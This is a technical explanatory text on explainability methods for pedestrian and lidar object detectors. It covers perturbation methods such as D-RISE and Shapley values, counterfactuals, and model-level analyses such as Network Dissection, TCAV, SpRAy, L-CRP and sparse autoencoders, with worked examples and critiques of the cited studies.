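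The comparisons above all use camera images. The formulas also work for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, because many lidar detectors sort the points into a grid and compute feature maps over it. ODAM's weighting then produces a map over the grid cells around the vehicle. However, a gap in the point cloud, such as the shadow behind a solid object, can be informative, and an empty cell usually enters the network as zeros. Any method that multiplies a gradient by the input value gives that cell no attribution, even if the detector relies on the gap.

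## Explaining one detection by changing the input

Computing gradients requires the network's weights. A carmaker that buys its pedestrian detector as a sealed component doesn't have the weights, but it can still alter an image, run the detector again and compare the two outputs. Researchers call explanation methods that do this perturbation methods. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) traces them back to Zeiler and Fergus, who covered parts of photographs with grey masks and watched how a classifier's output changed.

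Like a plain gradient, covering one region at a time can mislead because two regions both look unimportant if either alone is enough for a high score. Hiding regions in combination solves this, but a grid of 16 by 16 cells allows 2²⁵⁶ combinations, roughly 10⁷⁷. Ivanovs and colleagues consider the huge number of combinations the main challenge for attribution methods. In practice, a method can try only a few thousand, so how it picks them matters a great deal.

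### D-RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, picked the combinations at random to explain image classifiers. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted the idea to detectors under the name D-RISE. A classifier gives a "dog" score for every masked picture, but a detector gives a new set of boxes each time, so D-RISE also has to work out which box, if any, still marks the woman.

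D-RISE first makes masks, each from a 16 by 16 grid in which it keeps each cell with a probability of 0.5 and hides the rest. It enlarges the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, which softens the borders between cells, and crops it at a random offset so that the borders fall in different places each time. Multiplying the image by the mask sets the hidden pixels to zero, usually black.

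The detector then runs on the masked image. D-RISE describes each candidate $j$ by its box $L_j$, its class probabilities $P_j$ and its objectness $O_j$, which is the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any class. The similarity between this candidate and the target detection $t$ is

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

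The first factor is the overlap of the boxes. The second equals 1 if the two lists of class probabilities have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. Because D-RISE multiplies the factors, one low value is enough to make the similarity low. For each mask $M_i$, the method takes the candidate most similar to the target and uses that similarity as the mask's weight. The map is the weighted sum of the masks:

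$$w_i = \max_j\, s\big(d_t, d_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad H = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

A pixel is bright if the detector tended to find the object when that pixel was visible. The masks cover the whole image, so the map can also highlight things outside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a tap helped their detector find a sink, and ski poles helped it find skis.

In this invented example, the detector relies mainly on the woman herself. Each of three masks hides one region and leaves everything else visible.

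| Hidden region | Box overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing stripes | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Legs | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Torso | no matching candidate | – | – | 0 |

The torso is visible under the first two masks, so its value is 0.68 + 0.27 = 0.95. The legs are visible under the first and third, which gives 0.68, and the stripes under the second and third, which gives 0.27. The torso is therefore brightest on the map, followed by the legs, and the stripes are much dimmer.

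A wall at the edge of the frame would also get 0.95 in this example, because none of the three masks hides it. Random masks reduce this problem because they hide the wall half of the time whether or not the detector finds the woman. Over thousands of masks, the wall gets about half of the total weight, while a torso that is essential to the detection gets nearly all of it. The neutral value in a D-RISE map is therefore somewhere in the middle of the scale. Regions below it made the detection worse, and a reader who assumes that dark areas are irrelevant will overlook them.

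The similarity measure can also miss a proportional drop in the class scores. If a mask cut every class score to a fifth, the proportions would stay the same and the second factor would still be 1. The objectness score might reflect the drop, but Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage detector, doesn't output one, so Petsiuk and colleagues leave that factor out.

D-RISE maps also depend on the share of the image that the masks hide. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023) varied this share in *BSED* and got visibly different maps for the same detection. If the masks hide too much of a small or difficult object, the detector almost never finds it, nearly all the weights are close to zero, and the map is mostly noise. The right share differs from object to object, and an engineer has no obvious way to know it in advance.

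### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For an image, the players are regions and the winnings are the target score. It is the method of switching inputs on in every possible order that Sundararajan and colleagues compared with integrated gradients. If $N$ is the set of $n$ regions and $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, region $i$ receives

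$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what region $i$ adds to a group of regions that are already visible, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly that group comes before region $i$.

The stripe-dependent detector from the earlier example scored 0.91 with the woman and the stripes, 0.34 with the woman alone and 0.78 with the stripes alone. Suppose it scores 0.02 with neither. Adding the woman first raises the score by 0.32, and adding her second raises it by 0.13, so her Shapley value is the average, 0.225. Adding the stripes first raises the score by 0.76, and adding them second raises it by 0.57, so their Shapley value is 0.665. The two values sum to 0.89, the difference between the score with both and the score with neither.

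The number of detector runs needed doubles with each added region, from four for two regions to about a million for 20. Kuroki and Yamasaki therefore use random masks again. For each region, they subtract the average score when it is hidden from the average score when it is visible. They do this with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image visible and average the four results. A region that lowers the score now gets a negative value, and the result depends much less on any single masking level.

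Shapley values are attractive because they are guaranteed to add up to the score, but estimating them by sampling weakens that guarantee. On the COCO photographs, Kuroki and Yamasaki measured an average discrepancy of 0.18 on a score that can't exceed 1. With a single masking level, the discrepancy was 0.51. They also report that regions whose removal hardly changed the score received an average value of 0.33 from D-RISE and about 1.4 millionths from their own method. This comparison exaggerates their method's advantage, because the method divides a total of at most 1 among a few hundred thousand pixels, so even an average pixel gets only a few millionths.

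The formula doesn't specify what replaces a hidden region, and different replacements give different Shapley values. Kuroki and Yamasaki use black. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead averages the score over what the hidden regions might have contained, according to a dataset. Kuroki and Yamasaki object that this makes the explanation depend on the dataset. That dependence could make a shortcut harder to find. If most of the pedestrians in the dataset stand on zebra crossings, the content that replaces the stripes will often include stripes. Hiding them then appears to have little effect, and the attribution understates the correlation the engineer is looking for. Always replacing the stripes with bare asphalt would be more useful because it would measure how much the score depends on this road having stripes.

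### Regions that matter in combination

A Shapley value gives each region one number, which can hide how regions work together. In the example above, the woman would add 0.32 and the stripes 0.76 if each were the only region, but together they add 0.89, less than the sum of 1.08. The difference of −0.19 is their interaction, which is negative because each can partly substitute for the other. A positive interaction would mean that the detector needs both.

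*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024, since revised) takes interactions into account by building up the image step by step. Its method, VX-CODE, starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds whichever patch most increases the similarity to the original detection. It can also add two or three patches at a time, trying their combinations. A second version starts with the full image and removes patches to reduce the similarity as fast as possible.

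The two versions can explain the same detection differently. For a surfboard, adding patches selected the board and the sea around it, while removing patches selected only the board. Both explanations can be right, because the adding version searches for a small set of patches that is enough for the detection, and the removing version searches for patches whose loss destroys it. The adding version is more useful to an engineer who suspects a shortcut, since the removing version may miss background that helps the detector.

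For the transformer detector DETR on COCO, VX-CODE reached an insertion score of 0.904, compared with 0.839 for D-RISE and 0.659 for ODAM. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.053, compared with about 0.15 for both other methods. But VX-CODE chooses its patches by optimizing almost exactly what these tests measure. Yamauchi and colleagues also use the version that adds patches for the insertion test and the version that removes them for the deletion test, while other methods have to use one map for both. VX-CODE's lead shows that its search works well, but it is weaker evidence that its maps describe the detector better in other respects.

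Searching for patches has become common for newer detectors too. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for large models that detect many kinds of objects. On one of these models, Grounding DINO, Yamauchi and colleagues measured insertion scores of 0.946 for that method and 0.962 for VX-CODE, and deletion scores of 0.300 and 0.211, respectively. The comparison covers only 100 detections.

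*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) considers perturbation methods closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients because they measure what the model does when evidence is present or absent. It also notes that most of them, however they choose their masks, reduce the result to one score per region. VX-CODE's sequence of patches keeps somewhat more information, but the final heat map that a reviewer sees omits the extra information.

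### Occlusion in lidar point clouds

Software can delete points from a lidar scan, much as it can blacken pixels in an image. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) used this in *OccAM's Laser* to build what they describe as the first attribution method for lidar detectors. Deleting points one by one would take too many runs, so they divide space into cubes with 20 cm edges and keep or delete all the points in a cube together. They rotate and shift the grid of cubes at random for every run, so that each point gets its own attribution value.

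A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away, so a deletion rate that barely affects the near car would remove the far one. Schinagl and colleagues therefore keep a larger share of the cubes at greater distances, with 15% kept at 25 metres. Each point's value is the average similarity between the original detection and its best match, over all runs that included the point. They measure similarity by multiplying the confidence score by separate values for the position, size and orientation of the 3D box, because overlap alone isn't precise enough to register small changes.

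The maps explained several errors of PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector. It mistook a dumpster for a car, apparently because the upper rear edge resembled a roof rail, and a trailer for a car because of its licence plate, which reflects laser light strongly. For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most. PointPillars even detected some objects in boxes that contained no points, and the maps traced these detections to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground. OccAM can't give a value to a missing point, but it highlights the points around the gap.

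### Computing cost

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE runs the detector 5,000 times per image. Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, a fast one-stage detector, or 14 milliseconds per run. All the detections in an image can share these runs, so a crowded street takes no longer than an empty one. At 10 frames per second, explaining one hour of video would take a single graphics processor 36,000 × 70 seconds, or about 29 days.

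| Method | Detector | Graphics processor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | YOLOv3 | Tesla V100 | 70 s per image |
| D-RISE | Faster R-CNN | Tesla V100 | 170 s per image |
| BSED (sampled Shapley values) | YOLOv5s | Tesla V100 | 174 s for one map |
| OccAM, 3,000 masks | PointPillars | RTX 3090 | 50 s per point cloud |
| VX-CODE, pairs of patches | DETR | RTX A6000 | 768 s per detection |
| VX-CODE, pairs, with shortcuts | DETR | RTX A6000 | 96 s per detection |

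The timings come from different hardware and detectors, so only large differences are meaningful. On Kuroki and Yamasaki's own setup, D-RISE took 47 seconds, a little over a quarter of the time their method took. The shortcuts in VX-CODE limit the pairs to the 30 most promising patches and stop trying pairs once a tenth of the patches are in place. They hardly reduce accuracy. Another approach, HSIC, needs fewer masks because it uses a statistical measure of dependence instead of a plain average, according to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*.

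These methods are all too slow to compete with ODAM for checking every frame in a moving car. Kuroki and Yamasaki argue that users in safety-critical fields may accept a slower method if it is more accurate. That is reasonable for a few hundred frames chosen by a test team, such as those with missed pedestrians, and independent runs can be done in parallel on many processors.

### Missed objects

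Engineers must identify missed objects before they can explain why the network missed them. *LFA* (2026), a study of how a driving system might notice its own errors, uses a common definition of a miss. It matches each detection to the labelled object of the same class that it overlaps most, if their intersection over union is at least 0.5, and counts every unmatched labelled object as missed. This works only on labelled test images, because the correct boxes aren't available on the road.

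D-RISE can take such a label as its target. The engineer draws a box around the boy between the parked cars, sets the objectness to 1, the probability of "pedestrian" to 1 and all other class probabilities to 0, and runs the method as usual. In Petsiuk and colleagues' example, a detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that a map like this points to a failure in later processing, such as in non-maximum suppression. They take a map with no relevant regions to mean that the network never learned the necessary features.

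In the street example, the similarity without a mask helps to check that reading. The farther man's is high, which points to the removal of duplicates as the cause. The boy's is low, but his map may still look clear because software normally stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, however small the values are. The map therefore has to be shown with the unmasked similarity.

An engineer with access to the detector's candidates from before the threshold can start a gradient method from the boy's candidate. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that gradient methods can't explain missed objects because they have no starting point. D-RISE's advantage on missed objects depends on the same access, because it compares the target with those candidates. A sealed component that outputs only final detections would return nothing near the boy for most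 masks, so most of the weights would be zero.

Kuroki and Yamasaki also try to repair the miss. YOLOv5s had missed a person, and their map showed negative values in the background. After they blacked out a small number of the most negative pixels, the model detected the person. They also corrected the label of a dog that the model had classified as a horse. This is good evidence that something in the picture was partly responsible for the low score, in addition to any missing features. It is weaker evidence that such backgrounds cause misses in general, because Kuroki and Yamasaki chose the pixels to raise this one score, and a few isolated black pixels don't occur on a real road.

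An explanation can name the component of the detector that failed instead of giving a map. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) does this for missed objects and distinguishes five failure mechanisms. In Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector RetinaNet, the mix of mechanisms differed significantly between standard image collections and robots in use. A maker therefore can't assume that detectors on its own vehicles miss objects for the same reasons as in a public benchmark.

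Numerical tests of explanations for detection errors do not yet cover every type of error. Yamauchi and colleagues tested explanations of 200 detections with the wrong class and 200 with a badly placed box, but did not include missed objects. VX-CODE had the best scores on both groups. In one case, the sky had led the detector to label a dog as a bird.

### Counterfactual explanations

An attribution map shows where the evidence is but, as Xiang and colleagues object, generally not which concepts the regions represent. A bright patch on the woman's legs leaves open whether their shape, their colour or their contrast with the road mattered. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed image instead. It is the smallest change to the input that changes the output in a specified way:

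$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the changed image, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $y'$ is the desired output. For a detector, the condition could be to remove a detection by lowering the score of the woman's best candidate below the threshold of 0.5, or to create one by raising the score of the boy's best candidate above it. A counterfactual can also add something absent from the frame. For example, moving the parked car back half a metre would add the boy's hidden legs.

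The smallest change that meets the definition is often faint noise that explains nothing to an engineer, because neural networks can change their output when pixels change in ways people can't see. Most methods for images therefore use a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic pictures, and look for the smallest change that yields a picture the model can produce.

*SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023) did this for driving scenes. It explained a classifier that looks at a whole frame and chooses "move forward" or "stop/slow down", rather than an object detector. A generator receives the frame, a Grad-CAM map of the classifier and the opposite decision, and produces a new frame. Its training rewards frames that look realistic and fit the opposite decision, and penalizes changes to pixels that Grad-CAM marked as unimportant. In one frame, SAFE changed the decision from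 stop to go by fading out the vehicle ahead. In another, it faded a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light.

The second example explains little because it makes three changes at once and doesn't show which were needed to change the classifier's decision. An engineer would have to undo them one at a time to find out. SAFE changed the decision in 93.8% of cases, slightly fewer than the 97.3% and 96.1% published for the earlier methods STEEX and OCTET, but its pictures were more realistic by two standard measures.

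Samadi and colleagues' further conclusion, that the classifier had learned to focus on relevant features, doesn't follow from the concentration of changes on vehicles and pedestrians. The training penalty kept the changes inside the Grad-CAM regions, so their location mostly repeats what Grad-CAM had already marked. If the classifier relied on something that Grad-CAM missed, the penalty would discourage SAFE from changing it. This criticism doesn't affect the finding that the classifier chose "go" for the edited frame, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on that frame again.

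### Unnatural inputs

All masking methods face the objection that a photograph with half its area blacked out is unlike anything in the network's training data. When the score falls, we can't tell from the fall alone whether the cause is the lost evidence or the strangeness of the picture. A black rectangle over the woman's legs removes the legs but also adds a dark shape with straight edges, which the detector might take for a bollard or part of a car. This matters in a safety argument because the claim is about ordinary roads, and the network may behave quite differently on scenes that no camera would record.

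Random masks all make the image strange to a similar degree, so comparing results across masks cancels some of that effect. D-RISE's masks also have soft borders, which avoid sharp artificial edges. Both properties help with ranking regions, but the network may still use different evidence in a half-hidden scene than in a complete one.

The objection is weaker for lidar. Schinagl and colleagues argue that groups of neighbouring points often go missing in real scans, for example when one object stands in front of another. But a real obstacle also adds its own points and hides everything behind it. Their sampling instead deletes 85% of the cubes at 25 metres and scatters the gaps throughout the scene.

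Inpainting replaces the hidden region with content that fits its surroundings, which removes most of the visible strangeness but can also restore the evidence that the engineer meant to remove. An inpainting program will probably fill a gap in a zebra crossing with more stripes, and it may fill a gap below a torso with legs. The score then stays high, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the region didn't matter. Generated replacements like those in SAFE give more control, because the engineer can ask for a particular change, but the generator learned from driving images too. If pedestrians nearly always appeared on crossings in those images, the generator may be unable to draw a convincing pedestrian on bare asphalt.

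A more modest reply is to use several replacements. Yamauchi and colleagues, for example, tested blurring as well as blank patches. An engineer can fill the same region with black, with a blur and with painted asphalt, and accept a conclusion only if it holds for all three. In the invented example, painting asphalt over the stripes lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.34. If black lowers it to 0.22 and a blur to 0.37, the choice of filling is unlikely to explain the drop. If he covers the woman's dark coat instead, the score might be 0.89 with black but 0.45 with light grey. The detector would then evidently be using the contrast between the coat and the road. If he had tried only black, he would have concluded that the coat was irrelevant.

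## Explaining what the whole model has learned

A safety engineer who has seen the stripes highlighted in three maps doesn't know whether she has found three odd frames or a general weakness of the detector. Model-based explanations address this question by describing what the whole network has learned. Some methods search the network's internal activations for concepts that people can name, while others collect thousands of instance-based explanations and look for patterns. A maker can also design the network so that its scores come from quantities people can interpret.

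### Matching channels to labelled concepts

The most direct approach treats each channel of a convolutional layer as a small detector and checks what it detects. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* with Broden, a collection of images they assembled from several existing datasets. Its labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and most of them mark the exact pixels they apply to.

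They run every image through the network and record all activations of channel $k$. They then choose a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. After enlarging each activation grid to the size of its image, they mark the pixels above $T_k$, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the match between channel and concept is

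$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is the same intersection over union used for bounding boxes, except that the sums run over all images that have labels of the same kind as $c$. Bau and colleagues count the channel as a detector for the concept if the result exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed that threshold, they use the one with the highest score.

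A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose the masks of one channel cover 100,000 pixels, the "crosswalk" labels cover 300,000, and the two share 30,000. The score is the shared area divided by the combined area of 370,000 pixels, or about 0.08. That is twice the threshold, although 70% of the channel's strongest activations lie on something else. The score can't get very high anyway, because the 0.5% cut keeps the masks smaller than most labelled objects. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. That is enough for comparing networks, but anyone who calls channel 93 "the crosswalk detector" in a safety file should also state how often the channel responds to other things.

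People checked the method's labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image network, that was trained to recognize places. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the method's labels for channels that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method labeled one channel "crosswalk", while the human label was "horizontal lines". This difference would matter in a pedestrian detector, because a channel for horizontal lines might also respond to shutters, railings and stairs, and the shortcut would then extend far beyond crossings.

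In another experiment, Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 channels with 256 weighted mixtures of them. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's outputs need not change. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. A network can therefore use a concept without having any single channel for it, so failing to find a "crosswalk" channel isn't evidence that the detector doesn't use that concept. Finding one doesn't prove that the detector relies on it either, since later layers may give that channel no weight.

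### Concept directions and the TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) addressed both problems with TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". TCAV represents a concept as a direction that may combine many channels, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the target score.

To test for stripes, an engineer collects photographs of zebra crossings and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network up to layer $l$, which turns each photograph into a list of activations. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector $v_C$ perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the side with the crossings, is the concept activation vector. For an input $x$ with activations $f_l(x)$ and target score $h$, the sensitivity to the concept is

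$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f_l(x))\cdot v_C$$

This is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move a little way along $v_C$. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which the rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x\in X : S_C(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

Kim and colleagues take $X$ to be all images of one class. For a detector, $X$ can be a set of detections. If the engineer tests 200 detected people and the rate is positive for 164 of them, the TCAV score is 0.82.

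This number means little by itself, because any two sets of photographs, even random ones, give a boundary and therefore a direction. A meaningless direction can also easily score 0.9 or 0.1 rather than about 0.5. The same final layers compute all 200 pedestrian scores, so the gradients may point in similar directions, and most of them then have the same sign along any given vector.

The engineer therefore repeats the fit 50 times with fresh random photographs, and also fits 50 vectors that separate one random set from another. If the stripe vectors score between 0.74 and 0.88 and the random ones between 0.35 and 0.66, the original 0.82 reflects something about stripes. The 0.82 would have been luck if the two ranges mostly overlapped, for example at 0.21 to 0.95 and 0.08 to 0.94.

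Kim and colleagues typically repeat the fit 500 times and use a t-test to check whether the average concept score differs from 0.5. In a test with zebras, this removed a "dotted" concept that had scored high in one layer. But with 500 repetitions, even very small differences are significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 passes the test. The concept score also uses only the sign of $S_C(x)$, so a detection counts the same whether its own score barely rises along the stripe direction or depends entirely on the stripes. A report of 0.82 should therefore include the range of scores for random concepts and the typical size of $S_C(x)$.

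Two applications suggest that TCAV can still be informative. Kim and colleagues trained four classifiers on captioned pictures, with some of the captions wrong, then tested their accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how much each network relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed that estimate. Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

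Choosing the example photographs is difficult because the vector represents whatever distinguishes them from the random set. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the example photographs. Photographs of zebra crossings share asphalt, daylight and kerbs as well as stripes. An engineer can reduce this problem with a relative vector, which separates crossings from similar stretches of road without stripes.

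Position is an additional problem for detectors. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer into one long list, with an entry for each channel at each position. If the stripes are always at the bottom of the example photographs, the vector describes stripes at the bottom of a picture, but a street scene can have them almost anywhere. Using photographs with stripes in many positions helps, and so does fitting the vector to small patches of the layer.

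*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety mechanisms for neural networks, covers the analysis of intermediate representations. Co-author Gesina Schwalbe, of the supplier Continental, has also worked with other colleagues on concepts inside pedestrian detectors, where body parts are natural concepts to look for. Such an analysis could help explain why a detector misses people. Suppose a linear model that detects legs from the output of a middle layer finds them on 640 of 1,000 pedestrians that the detector missed. For those 640, the evidence reached the middle layer, but the later layers failed to use it. For the other 360, the legs may have been hidden, or the early layers may never have picked them up. The two groups probably need different remedies. Houben and colleagues expect safety arguments to combine many mechanisms, because most mechanisms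 target only one kind of weakness.

### Sorting thousands of attribution maps

TCAV tests only concepts that people have chosen. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) instead groups attribution maps, so that a person has to inspect only a few groups. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named the problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

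The procedure computes a layer-wise relevance propagation map for every image of a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then connects similar maps in a graph and calculates a series of eigenvalues, which describe how cleanly the graph splits into groups. Each completely separate group contributes an eigenvalue of 0. If the series begins 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and then jumps to 0.4, the maps form four fairly distinct groups. A person then looks at examples from each group and works out what the maps have in common.

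Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. For the class "horse", the older model's maps formed four groups:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide photographs

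The tag was a line of text in a lower corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing it. Cutting the tag out greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show directly that the classifier's output depended on the tag.

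The neural network hardly reacted to the tag, but SpRAy revealed a different shortcut in it. The software had padded the borders of pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted those borders, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. This is probably the study's most useful result for a safety engineer, since it shows that sorting the maps can reveal a weakness that experts miss when they inspect the maps themselves.

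The two groups for the same tag also show a limitation of SpRAy, which compares where the relevance lies but not what is there. The tag was probably in different places depending on the shape of the photograph. Zebra stripes can appear to the left or right of a pedestrian or below, so the maps that highlight them might scatter over many groups. Cropping each map around the detected box would help, because the stripes would then usually be near the lower edge.

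Later work has changed the method only moderately. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses an intermediate result of the clustering to plot each map as a point on a plane, so that people can spot groups by eye in larger datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy on images of the digit 0, half of them red and half white. The maps formed two clear groups, one for decisions based on colour and one for decisions based on shape. This was an easy case because the shortcut affected half of the images. The study also notes that the original work doesn't explicitly justify choosing spectral clustering over other techniques.

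### Splitting a detection's relevance by concept

SpRAy's first results concern classifiers. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues developed a method called L-CRP for models that locate objects, described in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022). They observe that an ordinary attribution map for a detector often just resembles the detected box, so it adds little to the detector's output.

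L-CRP treats every channel as a concept. It propagates relevance backwards from the class score of one box and sums the relevance that each channel receives over all positions. To locate the evidence for one channel, it repeats the backward pass but lets relevance through only that channel. To show what the channel stands for, it displays the training images in which the channel was most relevant. Averaging the results over many detections describes the model as a whole.

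Dreyer and colleagues tested the ranking of channels by setting the most relevant ones to zero, one after another, and measuring how far the prediction's score fell. They did this for 100 randomly chosen predictions per layer. The table shows the results for two detectors trained on COCO photographs. A higher score in the table means the ranking found channels with more influence. The last column gives the share of channels someone would have to study to cover 80% of the total attribution.

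| How the method ranks channels | Fall in score, YOLOv5 | Fall in score, YOLOv6 | Channels to study, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, epsilon rule | 2.39 | 1.45 | 22.5% |
| Relevance, gamma rule | 2.02 | 1.34 | 17.8% |
| Plain gradient | 1.81 | 1.09 | 27.3% |
| Largest activation | 1.46 | 0.83 | 44.4% |

Relevance clearly beats activation, which supports the objection to labelling channels only by what activates them. Its advantage over the plain gradient is less general, since the gradient scored higher than the epsilon rule on both segmentation models in the study. In a layer with 512 channels, the 17.8% in the last column is about 91 channels, and a reviewer would still have to look at example images for each of them.

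To measure reliance on background, Dreyer and colleagues compute a context score for each channel. It is the share of the channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over $n$ detections:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{object}} a^+_{p,i}(x_j)}{\sum_{p} a^+_{p,i}(x_j)}$$

Here $a^+_{p,i}(x_j)$ is the positive relevance of pixel $p$ through channel $i$ in image $x_j$. If a stripe channel has 30 units of relevance on the road around the woman and 10 inside her box, its score for that detection is 0.75. The true reliance on background could be higher, because the 10 units inside the box may come from stripes visible between her legs. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this error for segmentation models by using pixel-exact outlines, but they have only boxes for detectors.

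They checked the context scores by replacing backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and recording how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between this change and the context score was 0.80 for YOLOv5, 0.71 for YOLOv6, and 0.55 and 0.68 for the two segmentation models. A correlation of 0.71 means the context score accounts for about half of the variation in this change. Both quantities come from the same relevance calculation, so their agreement shows that L-CRP locates a channel's evidence fairly consistently, but it doesn't directly show that the detector's score depends on the background.

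Direct evidence comes from experiments that changed the image or the network. YOLOv6 used dog channels when it detected frisbees. In one photograph, it no longer detected the frisbee after software painted over the dog. Setting the dog channels to zero reduced the frisbee output by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. YOLOv6 therefore did rely on the dog channels, but only slightly on average. The missed frisbee is a single example, and the retouching itself may have contributed to it.

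Such reliance can arise when one object rarely appears without another in the training data. There, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Removing person channels affected surfboard detections more than removing surfboard channels affected person detections, and in some pictures removing three background channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. Before running any explanation method, the maker of the pedestrian detector can check for a similar pattern by counting how many pedestrians in the training data stand on crossings.

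### Sparse autoencoders

L-CRP's assumption that each channel represents one concept often fails. In YOLOv6, Dreyer and colleagues found a channel for wavy textures that responded to blankets on beds, bird feathers and the water around boats. A reviewer who saw only the boat images would call it a water channel.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures without a list of concepts. It is a small additional network that learns to rebuild the activations $h$ of one layer from a much longer list of features $z$, of which only a few are active at a time:

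$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations $\hat h$. The second penalizes active features, with weight $\lambda$. For a layer with 512 channels, the list might have 8,000 features, with about 30 active at any position. If training succeeds, blankets, feathers and water each get their own feature. People or software then name the features from the images that activate them most.

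Sparse autoencoders became prominent through work on language models, and by mid-2024 researchers had used them on models with billions of parameters. Researchers have also trained them on image networks, but in both settings the method has problems that matter for a safety argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Some features never become active, and others duplicate each other. A feature can also split, for instance into one for stripes in sun and another for stripes in shade. Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature for stripes stays inactive because a more specific one, such as stripes under a pedestrian, is active instead. An engineer who tests only the general feature would then miss the cases with pedestrians, which are the ones she cares about.

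Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting values. If one run produces a stripe feature and the next doesn't, its absence from the second run is not evidence about the detector. An engineer should at least train several autoencoders and report which features recur. She should also run the detector on the rebuilt activations. If its miss rate rises from 4% to 7%, the features have lost information the detector needs, possibly including information about a hazard.

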